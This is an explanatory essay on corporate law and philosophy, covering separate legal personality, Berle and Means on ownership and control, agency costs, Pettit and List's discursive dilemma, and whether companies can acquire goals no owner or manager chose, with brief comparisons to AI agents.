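# Whether corporations have goals of their own, and who answers for the decisions their algorithms make

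## What is a corporation, and whose goals is it supposed to serve?

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right. It can own land, sign contracts, borrow money, sue and pay damages in its own name, and it carries on when its founders sell up or die. Many universities, charities and cities are corporations. So are nearly all large businesses, which raise money by selling shares and which most people call companies.

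The investors who put up a company's money, the directors who oversee it and the managers who run it are usually different people, and they want different things. For a century, economists and lawyers have argued about whose wishes should prevail and whether a company can have goals of its own, apart from those of the people in it. Both disputes raise new questions when a company hands decisions to software that neither its owners nor its managers can fully inspect.

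### A person made by law

The classic English authority is *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, a House of Lords case reported in 1897. Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "a different person altogether" from the people who sign its founding document, even if the same people go on managing the same business and taking the profits. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) illustrates the rule with Henry Ford. People would ordinarily say that Ford owned a great many factories, but in law they all belonged to a corporation in which he and his family held the shares.

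A corporation is a legal person that is hard to destroy. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, borrows an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari in which a disaster kills every Peugeot employee and flattens every assembly line. The company could still borrow money, hire new staff and build again, and only the law can end it.

Separate personality usually comes with limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the company cannot pay its debts, its creditors have no claim on the shareholders' personal property. A shareholder's personal creditors, in turn, can seize his shares but not the company's property. Together, these rules let thousands of strangers pool their money without looking into one another's debts.

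A corporation's shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. The board appoints the chief executive, approves major decisions and can dismiss the managers who carry them out. Managers run the business from day to day. Fama and Jensen (1983) saw this division as a common way to limit the risk of letting some people make decisions with other people's money, because the people who propose and carry out decisions are not the ones who approve and monitor them.

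### How ownership came apart from control

On paper, then, power runs from the shareholders down, but Means doubted that it did in practice. He argued that ownership combines an interest in how an enterprise fares with power over what it does, and that the two can be separated. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interest but a guardian has the power. Means thought that most shareholders in large American corporations had ended up in the child's position.

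His clearest example was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held 0.34 per cent of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent, and no director held as much as 0.1 per cent. A shareholder that small could attend the annual meeting and cast a vote that had no effect on the result, stay at home, or sign a proxy, a form that transferred the vote to a committee. The existing management picked the committee, and the committee's votes elected the directors. Managers who owned almost none of the stock could therefore virtually choose their own successors.

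Dispersed shareholding was only one way that control became separated from ownership. The Van Sweringen brothers used a stack of holding companies, each controlling the one below, to control railroads with more than two billion dollars of assets on an investment of under twenty million. Shareholders could still sometimes remove management. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, removed its chairman after they fell out, but he needed an expensive public campaign, and Means thought a less famous shareholder might have lost.

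Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle turned this research into a book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They wrote that the investor in a modern corporation has given up the position of an independent owner and may become a mere recipient of "the wages of capital". Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, reports that they counted 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies as controlled by managers, and that those companies held 58 per cent of the 200 companies' combined wealth.

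Fifty years later the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland analyzed data from the period. If managers in control were enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense, their pay should have been higher and their companies' profits lower. According to Bratton, they found no link between type of control and executive pay in any of three data sets, and a significant link with profits in only one of five regressions. Means, by then in his eighties, replied to critics at the conference that the book had never denied that such companies could be efficient. His reply was fair but limited. The tests bear on whether managers enriched themselves, not on who chose what the companies did.

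Today, institutional investors such as pension funds and fund managers hold 47 per cent of the equity in the world's listed companies, according to the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies. These institutions invest other people's savings, which adds another layer between the saver and the company. Ownership is also often concentrated. In nearly half of listed companies the three largest shareholders control more than half the equity, writes Londero in *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, and 60 per cent of the jurisdictions she covers now let companies issue shares with unequal votes, up from 44 per cent in 2020. A founder who holds the shares with more votes can keep control after selling most of the company. For the United States, Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed historical challenges to the idea that ownership is separate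 from control and still thought it an apt starting point. Elsewhere, the people without control are more often minority shareholders, who have to worry about a dominant owner.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own. Their main duties are loyalty, which forbids them to profit at the company's expense, and care, which requires them to inform themselves and make a reasonable effort. In Britain, under the Companies Act 2006, directors owe these duties to the company itself. They must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, while considering employees, suppliers, the community and others. American courts commonly say that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders.

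If directors are to serve "the company", someone has to say what is good for it. Watson sets out two answers that the Delaware judge William Allen distinguished. On the property conception, the company belongs to its shareholders and directors exist to make them richer. On the social entity conception, the state grants legal personality and limited liability for the general good, so directors owe some loyalty to everyone the company affects. Berle and Means gave both answers in one book. Bratton attributes this to the long time it took to write, since Berle began in the boom of the 1920s as the shareholders' champion and finished in the Depression, when he wanted corporations to serve national welfare. Watson's own reading is closer to the legal form. In her view, boards have since the seventeenth century served the shareholders' capital, a fund the company holds. Serving that fund differs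 from serving the shareholders as people, who may have other wishes.

In practice, courts give directors considerable discretion. Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares two cases in *Against Corporate Contractualism*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A manager who buys a jet with company money for his own use has breached his duty, but one who spends it on more public safety than regulations demand has not, even if profits fall, because that choice is within his business judgment. An economist who judges decisions only by shareholder wealth would count both as a loss to the owners.

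### The principal-agent problem

Economists treat the relation between shareholders and managers as one case of a much more common difficulty, the principal-agent problem. A *principal* gives a task to a *delegate* (whom economists call the "agent"). The delegate has his own interests, and the principal cannot see everything the delegate knows or does, so it is hard for the principal to get good service.

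Suppose a manager spends 100 of the company's money on a grand new headquarters. It is worth 60 to the owners, in extra business, and 20 to the manager, who likes the view. The owners lose 40 and the manager gains 20, so 20 is wasted. If he owned the whole company, he would be paying 100 for something worth 80 to him, and he would not build it. If he owns a tenth of the shares, he bears only 4 of the owners' loss and gains 20 privately, so he builds. On these numbers, he stops benefiting from the project only when he owns at least half the company, because his share of the loss is then at least 20.

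Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, built the standard analysis on this kind of reasoning. They noted that a manager who owns 95 per cent of the shares bears only 95 cents of each dollar of the firm's money he spends on his own comforts, and that his incentive to overspend grows as his stake shrinks. They suspected that the larger loss came from managers who stop looking for profitable new ventures because the search is tiring and most of the reward goes to others.

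They divided agency costs, the total price of the conflict, into three parts:

- **Monitoring**: what the principal spends to watch and restrain the delegate, including audits, budget limits and pay schemes.
- **Bonding**: what the delegate spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to ensure that the principal gets compensation if he misbehaves.
- **Residual loss**: what the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

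In the headquarters example, with no safeguards, the whole agency cost is a residual loss of 40. Suppose the owners pay 8 for an auditor, and the manager pays 2 for a policy that compensates the owners if he breaks the spending rules. He gives up the headquarters, but his smaller indulgences still cost the owners 10, so agency costs fall to 20. They will not fall to zero, because at some point further checking costs more than it saves, and sensible owners accept the remaining loss.

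A founder who sells most of his company can still bear the full loss from the headquarters. Say the company is worth 1,000 without the headquarters and 960 with it, and the founder sells 90 per cent of the shares while staying on as manager. Buyers who foresee the headquarters pay 864, which is 90 per cent of 960. The founder keeps shares worth 96, so his wealth comes to 960 and he bears the entire loss of 40. He values the building at 20, which leaves him 20 worse off than if he could have committed before the sale not to build it. Jensen and Meckling proved the general version of this result, which explains why a founder might volunteer for audits. It assumes that buyers correctly predict, on average, how the manager will behave.

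Jensen and Meckling found the same problem at every level of management, since a chief executive has to rely on divisional heads whom he cannot fully observe either. They also found it in universities, unions and government offices.

### A web of contracts, or a thing in itself?

In the same article, Jensen and Meckling made the bolder claim that most organisations are legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or common connecting point, for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers, customers and shareholders each strike a bargain, and for convenience the law lets them strike it with one fictional party instead of with each other. On this view, asking whether a company has a social responsibility misunderstands what sort of thing a company is. They observed that people seldom speak of the wheat market as a person with intentions, and that a company's behaviour is likewise the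 result of a balance among many people's conflicting aims. The legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Watson quotes, had earlier mocked the idea of corporate unity by saying that the hams in a butcher's shop are also a unit, because they all hang in the same shop.

A political argument lay behind the definition. Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, places it in 1970s America, when the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wanted the federal government to charter and discipline the largest corporations. Jensen and Meckling replied that nobody can impose a cost on a corporation as such. They argued that a new duty on a company takes money from its shareholders, workers or customers, and that talk of making "the corporation" pay hides which of these people will bear the cost.

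The rival picture treats the company as an entity in its own right. Rhee argues that the contract picture gets the law wrong. Jensen and Meckling's model needs a direct bargain between managers and shareholders, but in law the corporation stands between them and no such bargain exists. Legal agency also requires the principal to control the agent, and Berle and Means found that shareholders lacked that control. Much of a company's economic value comes from rules such as limited liability and perpetual existence, which private bargaining does not explain. A pedestrian run over by a company's van, for example, never agreed that the shareholders' savings should be out of reach. Rhee counts more than 12,000 citations of the contract picture's ideas in legal scholarship and very few in court judgments.

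Jennifer Hill of Monash University makes a related criticism in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She writes that calling the corporation a legal fiction was an old and respectable idea, but later readers took "fiction" to mean that the corporation does not exist. She adds that agency theory focuses attention only on the danger of managers cheating shareholders, and away from the harm that companies do to outsiders. The theory also fits poorly with start-ups, where investors often fight one another as much as they fight the managers.

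The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rhee's account of the law is well supported, and Jensen and Meckling never denied that the law creates the fiction. Their point about who ultimately bears a cost holds even if the corporation is real. Watson thinks each side correctly describes part of a hybrid, in which an entity holds a fund and shareholders have property rights in that fund.

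Neither the legal-person view nor the contract view settles whether a company has goals. A shell company with no staff is a full legal person, but nobody supposes that it wants anything. The contract view leaves more room for outcomes that nobody chose than its supporters usually acknowledge. If a company behaves like a market, it may well do things that no one in it decided on, just as no one decides the price of wheat.

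### Agents, and three ways of answering for an act

Economists, philosophers and software engineers use the word "agent" for different things, which causes confusion. At an insurance company, for example, the clerk who handles claims is a *delegate*, meaning that she carries out a task for someone else. The insurer itself may be a *group agent*, an organised collective that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. Whether any company fits that description is disputed, and the best-known argument that some do starts from cases in which a group holds a view that none of its members holds. If the insurer installs an AI system that investigates claims, writes to claimants and issues payments in pursuit of an assigned goal, without anyone approving each step, that system is an *AI agent*. It is also doing a delegate's job, whether or not it has interests of its own.

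"Responsible" is also ambiguous. Suppose the insurer rejects a valid claim because a table of exclusions contains an error. *Liability* means being bound by law to pay, repair or face punishment, and the insurer is liable for the claim even if the error was honest and nobody could have caught it. *Responsibility* means deserving moral blame or credit. A supervisor who noticed the error and let it stand is responsible for what followed, even if no court ever orders her to pay anything. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone who can change it or impose consequences, as the clerk does to her supervisor and the chief executive does to the board. An insurer that settles the claim but never tells anyone why it refused has met its liability without being held accountable.

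## Can a corporation hold a view that none of its members holds?

People sign a company's contracts and pour its concrete, and some of what they do counts as the company's own act. The philosopher Peter French argued that the company's internal decision structure determines which acts count. This structure consists of a chart of who may decide what and the rules for recognising a decision as the company's. He set out this view in a 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", and then in a book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984).

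When a buyer for a chain of bakeries orders forty tonnes of flour, the order counts as the chain's decision if her post lets her place orders of that size and she follows the purchasing policy. A sofa ordered for her own flat would not count, even if she used the same form. Her motives can also differ from the chain's. She may have picked the miller because she likes him, while the chain bought from him because its policy is to take the lowest bid. French held that reasons based on company policy belong to the company, and that a company therefore has intentions of its own.

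One can accept all this and still think that a corporation is nothing more than its people. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that saying a group believes or wants something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members do. On his view, the lowest-bid policy is what most of the directors want. A convincing reply needs an example of a group that holds a view most of its members reject. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, described a group whose view every member rejects.

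### Three workers and a pay rise

Pettit's example is a firm that belongs to its employees. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Three workers hold these opinions:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can we bear the loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
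|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker reasons correctly. A thinks the measure would not work, B thinks the danger is slight and C cannot spare the money, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. Yet each of the three reasons for giving it up has the support of two workers. If the chair holds a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the firm gives up the pay rise. If the chair asks only whether to give it up, all three vote against. The two methods give different results because a different pair of workers supports each reason, and no worker accepts all three.

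Under the first method, the chair can announce that the firm intends to forgo the rise when no one in the room intends it. The workers will later form their own intentions to carry out the decision, but those result from the firm's intention, so the firm's intention cannot consist of them. This is Pettit's answer to Quinton. He adds that the firm's intention is not mysterious, because anyone who copied the three workers exactly, with the same opinions and the same readiness to accept the procedure, would also have copied the firm's intention.

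The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the pattern in courts. Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he did something that such a contract forbids. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges think there was a contract, two think there was a breach, and two think the defendant is not liable.

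The workers could avoid the odd result by voting only on the sacrifice. Pettit replies that a group with a purpose builds up a record of judgments that eventually bears on a new question. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Every member may have a consistent budget in mind, but majorities may still vote against new taxes and for more spending in every area. A party that lets all three votes stand has a programme it cannot carry out and is ridiculed for it.

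Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every issue and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. It could also restore consistency by withdrawing an earlier judgment, as the party would if it decided in September that taxes will go up after all. But if a group did this whenever an earlier judgment became inconvenient, nobody would have reason to rely on what it said, so Pettit expects most lasting groups to let past judgments bind them much of the time.

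### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that majority voting is not the only culprit. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the members' judgments on logically connected issues into judgments of the group. It shows that no procedure can meet four conditions at once. The philosopher Lars Moen quotes them from the pair's later book in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), and in plain terms they are:

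- *Universal domain.* The procedure works for every combination of opinions the members might hold, provided each member has an opinion on every issue and does not contradict herself.
- *Collective rationality.* The group ends up with a view on every issue, and its views are consistent.
- *Anonymity.* Every member's opinions count equally, so it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- *Systematicity.* The group's view on an issue depends only on what the members think about that issue, and it depends on this in the same way for every issue.

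The example of the three judges shows why the conditions conflict. Exactly two judges accept each of the statements "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "those two things are not both true". Under anonymity, the court can consider only how many judges accept a statement, and under systematicity, it must treat statements with equal support alike. It must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the court would then hold that there was no contract and no breach, and yet that there were both. The argument also holds if the court requires a two-thirds majority or unanimity.

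A group therefore has to give up at least one condition. It could leave some issues undecided and adopt only views held by a very large majority. With four issues, requiring a majority of more than three quarters guarantees consistency, which for the three workers means unanimity. They would reject the sacrifice, which all of them oppose, but they would have no common view on the danger, the safety measure or the pay, and so could not explain the rejection. List and Pettit dismiss this option because such a group would too often be unable to reach a view.

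*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the paradox also disappears if members can stand in a row so that, on every issue, those in favour are all on one side of those against. The three workers cannot do this, because each of them disagrees with the other two on one of the reasons and would have to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends. Discussion might shift members' opinions enough to make such a row possible, but List and Pettit see no good reason to count on it, even in a panel of like-minded experts.

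The group could also drop anonymity and give one member the last word. List and Pettit object that this is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know. They prefer to relax systematicity, so that the group's view on one issue can depend on its members' views about others. The vote on reasons does this, since the workers' opinions about danger, effectiveness and pay determine the firm's view on the sacrifice.

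Another way to relax systematicity is to pick the consistent set of views that overturns the fewest individual votes. Adopting the sacrifice and all three reasons for it overturns six votes: the single "no" on each reason and the three votes against the sacrifice itself. Rejecting the sacrifice and one of the reasons overturns only four. The three workers therefore keep their pay rise, though they need a tie-break to decide which reason to reject. With the same opinions, they would give up the rise under a different set of rules.

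A firm's view on an issue can therefore depend on its members' opinions across related issues without matching their opinions on that issue. Suppose a second firm also votes on the reasons, but all three of its workers oppose the sacrifice because they think the danger is trivial. All three workers at each firm oppose the sacrifice, yet the first firm makes it and the second does not. To work out either firm's decision, an observer has to know what the workers think about the related questions and what procedure they follow.

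### What makes a group agent

Showing that a firm has a mind takes more than a single odd decision. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List, sets out three conditions that any intentional agent must meet, whether it is a person, an animal, a machine or an organisation. It must have states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs. It must have states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as desires or goals. And it must be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List's example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it.

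The workers' firm seems to qualify. It has recorded a judgment that the danger is serious, it aims to run a safe and solvent workshop, and it buys the equipment. Pettit admits that such a mind is limited. The firm has no senses or memory apart from its members', its judgments do not come in degrees, and it has no opinions outside its own business. He calls such groups persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

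List does not think every joint activity produces a group agent. Workers who go on strike share an aim and coordinate their actions, but they can remain individuals acting together. Pettit makes a similar point about friends who each intend to do something together and know that the others intend it too. Their shared intention does not guarantee that the group will keep its commitments consistent over time, which he thinks a group must do before it has a mind of its own.

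List argues from explanatory indispensability that some organisations really have goals and beliefs, rather than that people only talk as if they did. If the best explanation of something's behaviour has to credit it with a property, he holds, that is a provisional reason to believe it really has the property. Physicists believe in gravity on the same grounds. List argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without treating them as having goals and beliefs. Economists model a firm as a single actor seeking profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument doesn't apply to a crowd of pedestrians, because treating it as a single mind explains nothing about where its members walk.

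The argument depends on the word "cannot". An economist may treat a firm as one profit-seeker merely to save time. Jensen and Meckling, who described the firm as a web of contracts, wanted to explain what companies do by the incentives of the individuals involved. If explanations like theirs always worked, the group agent would be only a convenient shorthand. List's case is stronger when a company's behaviour stays the same even as its people change. If a company replaces its whole board and most of its managers over ten years but keeps applying the same policy in the same way, an observer who knows the policy will predict its behaviour better than one who has studied the individuals.

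List's conditions do not mention brains, and he thinks intentional agency can run on several kinds of "hardware". The hardware is biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in companies and states. He therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which people following procedures take the place of a computer's circuits. Both kinds of system combine information from several sources, and both need to keep their conclusions consistent and revise them when new evidence arrives.

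List also compares two tests. Alan Turing proposed to judge a machine's intelligence by whether an observer could tell its written answers from a person's. Daniel Dennett proposed that something is an intentional system if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. List expects that anything that passes one test will tend to pass a suitable version of the other, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems and well-organised companies can do well on them. Unlike Dennett, he treats success only as evidence, so a company that behaved as if it had goals would still have to meet the three conditions.

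List acknowledges a limit to the parallel between group agents and AI systems. People make up a group agent, so its views cannot change unless its members or their organisation change. Designers and operators only create an AI system and influence what it does, so once it is running, it can reach new conclusions without any change in them. The comparison is most useful for answering the objection that a company cannot have a mind because it has no brain. It adds no evidence that any particular company has goals of its own, and List says that being an intentional agent does not by itself make a company a fit target for blame.

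### Members who do not vote honestly

The pay sacrifice depends on three people answering honestly, and Moen argues that they have a good reason not to. Imagine that worker A foresees the result. He believes that the danger is serious, but he cares more about keeping the pay rise than about getting the firm's view of the danger right. So he votes that it is not serious, and the others vote as before:

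| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can we bear the loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | **No** (believes yes) | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Firm | No | Yes | Yes | No |

With one false vote, the firm no longer accepts that the danger is serious, so it keeps the pay rise, as all three workers wanted. But the firm is now on record as believing that the risk of electrocution is not serious, which two of its three workers think is false. B or C could also have saved the pay rise by lying about one of the other reasons.

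Moen builds his general argument on a university committee that must decide whether to give a junior academic a permanent post. The candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks he is both, another thinks he is only a good researcher, and the third thinks he is only a good teacher. If the two doubters care most about the outcome, they will vote tactically on research and teaching when those votes decide the appointment. If they care most about having the committee endorse their reasons, they will vote tactically on the appointment when it is decided by a direct vote.

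Moen then runs the example under three procedures: voting on the reasons, voting on the conclusion, and overturning the fewest votes. Under all three, the committee refuses the post when members care about the outcome and grants it when they care about the reasons. This challenges the argument for group agents, which relied on the choice of procedure to show that a group has a say in its own opinions. In Moen's example, the members' preferences alone determine the decision.

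Tactical voting can also leave a group believing something absurd. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. One opposes cutting emissions because it would harm the economy, and another because it would restrict individual liberty. To make sure that the party rejects the cuts, both vote that greenhouse gases do not cause warming. The party now officially holds a view that none of its members holds, but Moen thinks this counts against the idea that groups are agents. An observer could explain the mistake by looking at the members, but not by treating the party as a mind weighing evidence.

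List and Pettit knew about tactical voting and, by Moen's account, offered two remedies. One is to fit the procedure to what people care about. If the workers mainly want the firm to have the right view of the danger, the measure and the pay, letting their votes on those points determine the decision gives them no reason to lie. The other is to change what people care about, for example by building a culture in which colleagues approve of honest voting and disapprove of manipulation.

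Moen answers that the first remedy still leaves the members' preferences in control. He concedes that the second would rescue the group agent if it worked, but it needs colleagues to know one another's real opinions, to want one another's approval and to give that approval to honest voters. The last condition looks doubtful in the workers' firm, where A's lie got everyone the result they wanted. Moen reports that List and Pettit themselves had trouble seeing how to instil the right motives. Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem either. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, when issues are logically connected and a few modest conditions hold, the only rule that no one can manipulate makes a single member a dictator.

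Moen's argument is strong for a small committee that settles everything in one afternoon. Moen shows that members have an incentive to lie, but not how often they do, and assumes that they know how the others will vote. The argument is weaker when a group settles its reasons long before anyone knows what will follow from them. Pettit's party members could not vote dishonestly on taxes in March to steer a September decision that nobody had yet thought of. They could reopen the tax question in September, but doing so whenever it suited them would cost the party the consistency that made it look like a group agent.

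### Inconsistent groups

Brian Flanagan, a legal philosopher at Maynooth University, accepts the theorem but draws a different lesson from it in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017). The theorem implies that either some group intentions do not follow from members' opinions by any fixed rule, or some do not fit rationally with the group's own beliefs. Flanagan reads List and Pettit as choosing the first option because they assume that group agents are rational, whereas he chooses the second.

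Flanagan's reason is that a group cannot report its own intentions the way a person can. A person knows her own mind in a way nobody else does, but a group's spokesman has to find out what the group decided, just as an outsider would. For a court, that means counting the judges' votes and applying the court's rule. Flanagan concludes that if a group's intention followed no rule, nobody could identify it.

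Flanagan points to the 1949 United States Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* A majority of the justices voted for the result, but their published reasons did not form a consistent majority view. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers still say that the Court decided the case. Flanagan takes this as a sign that people will credit a group with an intention even when its majority beliefs do not support that intention.

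His claim that group agency is "non-rational" is therefore narrower than it sounds. He still thinks a group needs some minimum of order. If a committee preferred candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A, people would hesitate to say that it wanted any of them. He denies that groups reason the way a person does, but not that they have intentions. His argument therefore weakens the analogy between a company and a human mind more than the idea that a company can act on purpose.

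The firm that votes on reasons looks like a counterexample, since it follows a fixed rule and its decision fits its beliefs. Flanagan replies that a rule set in advance makes the firm consistent without any reflection on the conflict, and that rationality requires reflection. Pettit's proposal comes closer to such reflection, since he recommends that members who discover an inconsistency discuss it and vote again on which view to revise. Moen regards these discussions as bargaining among individuals, and Flanagan observes that courts do not hold such second votes.

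The weakest point in Flanagan's argument, at least for companies, is the claim that outsiders must go back to the votes. A supplier who watches a carmaker buy land, hire battery engineers and order machinery can learn a lot about its plans without knowing how its board voted. Flanagan doubts that conduct alone could reveal a decision as specific as offering a particular contract, and he may be right. But when people talk about a company's goals, they usually mean its broad, lasting aims, which are easier to see from outside.

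### Companies that do not vote

Few large companies let their employees vote on anything important. Shareholders and directors do vote, and a board of ten can fall into the same pattern as the three workers. Below the board, managers mostly give orders. If a chief executive settles a matter alone, the theorem gives no reason to look for a view beyond hers. One person's consistent opinions meet every condition except anonymity, which a hierarchy already violates.

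Pettit concedes that his equal voters are unrealistic, but replies that people can endorse a decision without voting on it, by going along with it when they could object or leave. In most organisations, officers and small committees make the detailed decisions and everyone else acquiesces in this way. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) moves further from voting. It requires a group agent to have members who knowingly, if not always willingly, accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a "constructed voice", and so enable the group to make and honour commitments. Morrison and Mota's theory of organisational purpose also defines a "corporate mind" without mentioning votes, as a set of long-lived beliefs and intentions that drives what an organisation does.

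These accounts fit an ordinary company better than the example of a workers' assembly does, but they leave open whether the company's views ever differ from those of the people at the top. A company whose policies only recorded its founder's opinions could still make commitments and keep them for decades.

When a company divides a decision among specialists, it can reach one that all of them oppose, even if nobody votes. Suppose a manufacturer will buy safety equipment once three managers have signed a form. The safety manager certifies that the danger is serious but thinks the equipment is useless. The chief engineer certifies that the equipment works but thinks it costs too much. The finance manager certifies that the company can afford it but thinks the danger is slight. All three sign honestly, and the company buys the equipment even though each of them thinks the purchase is a mistake.

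This company does not treat its managers' opinions equally, because each manager alone decides one question. A manager could still lie tactically, but this is riskier than in a show of hands because he would have to put his name to a false statement in his own field. A chief executive could also ask all three managers what they thought of the purchase as a whole, and then cancel it. How widely the committee result applies to hierarchical companies therefore depends on how many decisions go through without being considered as a whole by someone who could stop them.

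A decision that nobody supported is also different from a goal that nobody chose. Pettit assumes that the workers share a purpose before they vote, and the firm's surprising decision is about how to pursue it. A company that came to pursue a goal neither its owners nor its managers chose would be more worrying, and only evidence about real companies can show whether any exist.

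## Do real companies pursue goals that neither owners nor managers chose?

A family owns a chain of garages and wants to earn a steady living from honest repairs. Yet year after year, the garages sell motorists brake pads they do not need. Nobody in the family asked for this, and it could have happened in three ways.

The chain may be pursuing the family's goals badly. For example, an outdated diagnostic manual may lead mechanics to believe that good pads are worn. Or the branch managers may be pursuing goals of their own, such as a secret commission from the supplier, which would make this an ordinary principal-agent problem. Or the chain may have a lasting tendency to oversell, because its sales targets, habits and way of picking staff would lead almost anyone who worked there to oversell. Only such a tendency would be a reason to say that the chain has a goal its owners and managers never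 chose.

### The replacement test

The family could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The most informative change is to replace the people and see whether the conduct continues.

| Why the garages oversell | Correct the manual | Replace the managers | Change the targets and promotion rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain pursues the family's goals badly | Stops | Continues | Continues |
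| The managers pursue their own goals | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The chain has a lasting tendency | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Real cases are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the family sacks the managers for overselling, the new managers will know why, and any improvement may only mean that the family has finally given a clear order. A death or a long-planned retirement is a better test because it is unrelated to the overselling. The new managers also have to differ from the old ones, which they may not if the same people choose them. Someone also has to compare the chain with similar garages elsewhere, because if they all oversell, the cause may be the market.

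Pay is another complication. New managers on the same sales bonus may oversell for the same reason the old ones did. They all want money, and the bonus rewards them for selling brake pads that customers don't need. Whether to call this the managers' goal or the chain's is partly a matter of wording, but sacking the managers will not stop the overselling.

Conduct that outlasts the managers could also be a habit with no goal behind it. Suppose the family requires the garages to photograph old brake pads before fitting new ones. If the overselling then stops, it was a bad habit. If the garages start selling unnecessary wiper blades instead, they appear to be pursuing sales by any available means.

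### How a company could acquire such a goal

Owners often cannot measure what they care about, so they set a target for something they can measure. Suppose a family owns several garages. Each sees 100 cars a month, 60 of them need a repair, and the average repair costs 200. Honest work brings in 12,000 per garage, and the family makes that the monthly target. Ten years later cars are more reliable, only 45 in 100 need a repair, and honest work brings in 9,000. A manager can now miss the target by 25% or sell 15 repairs that nobody needs. The family chose the target when it matched their purpose, and nobody decided that it should come before that purpose. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described this displacement of goals in officials who came to treat a rule as an end in itself.

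Richard Cyert and James March explained in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) how routines can keep a company pursuing a goal. They described a company as a coalition of people who never fully resolve their conflicting aims. For example, the sales department wants large inventories, while the finance department wants small ones. The company deals with such demands one at a time, and old bargains become budgets and standard procedures that newcomers take as given. Managers look for alternatives mainly when results fall below target, and they start with options close to what they already do.

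Cyert and March also suggested that a company's next target depends on its last target, its own latest result and the results of comparable companies. If these have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a garage with a target of 12,000 that takes 12,600 while its rivals take 13,000 would get a new target of 12,380. If head office applies such a rule every year, overselling by either the chain or its rivals pushes the target up.

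Over some years, selection can also fit the staff to the target, although nobody set out to recruit dishonest mechanics. Mechanics who dislike overselling resign sooner, while those who are good at it win promotion and hire people like themselves. Competition sorts companies in a similar way. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that it favours firms that happen to make a profit, whatever they were trying to do. A market may therefore fill up with firms that behave as if they wanted profit above all else.

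A founding charter can also fix an organisation's purpose for as long as the organisation lasts. The trustees of a foundation that owns a newspaper may have to keep the paper politically independent a century after the founder's death, whatever they would prefer. No living owner or manager chose this goal, but the founder did. Targets, routines and selection are more troubling because they can produce a goal that nobody chose.

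### Organisations as decision systems

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, thought of a company as a system for making decisions. He worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. A review in Project Syndicate describes his book *Brain of the Firm* as an inquiry into how to keep information flowing in balance between decision-makers and the people they make decisions about. His best-known maxim is "the purpose of a system is what it does". An investigator who follows it would ignore a company's mission statement and look at how the company behaves.

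Taken literally, the maxim implies that garages exist to produce exhaust fumes, which nobody believes. A more defensible version would count a result as a purpose only if the system restores it after a disturbance. A thermostat brings a room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window, but no garage would try to bring back the fumes if its customers all bought electric cars. The replacement test applies the same idea to a company, with the loss of a manager as the disturbance.

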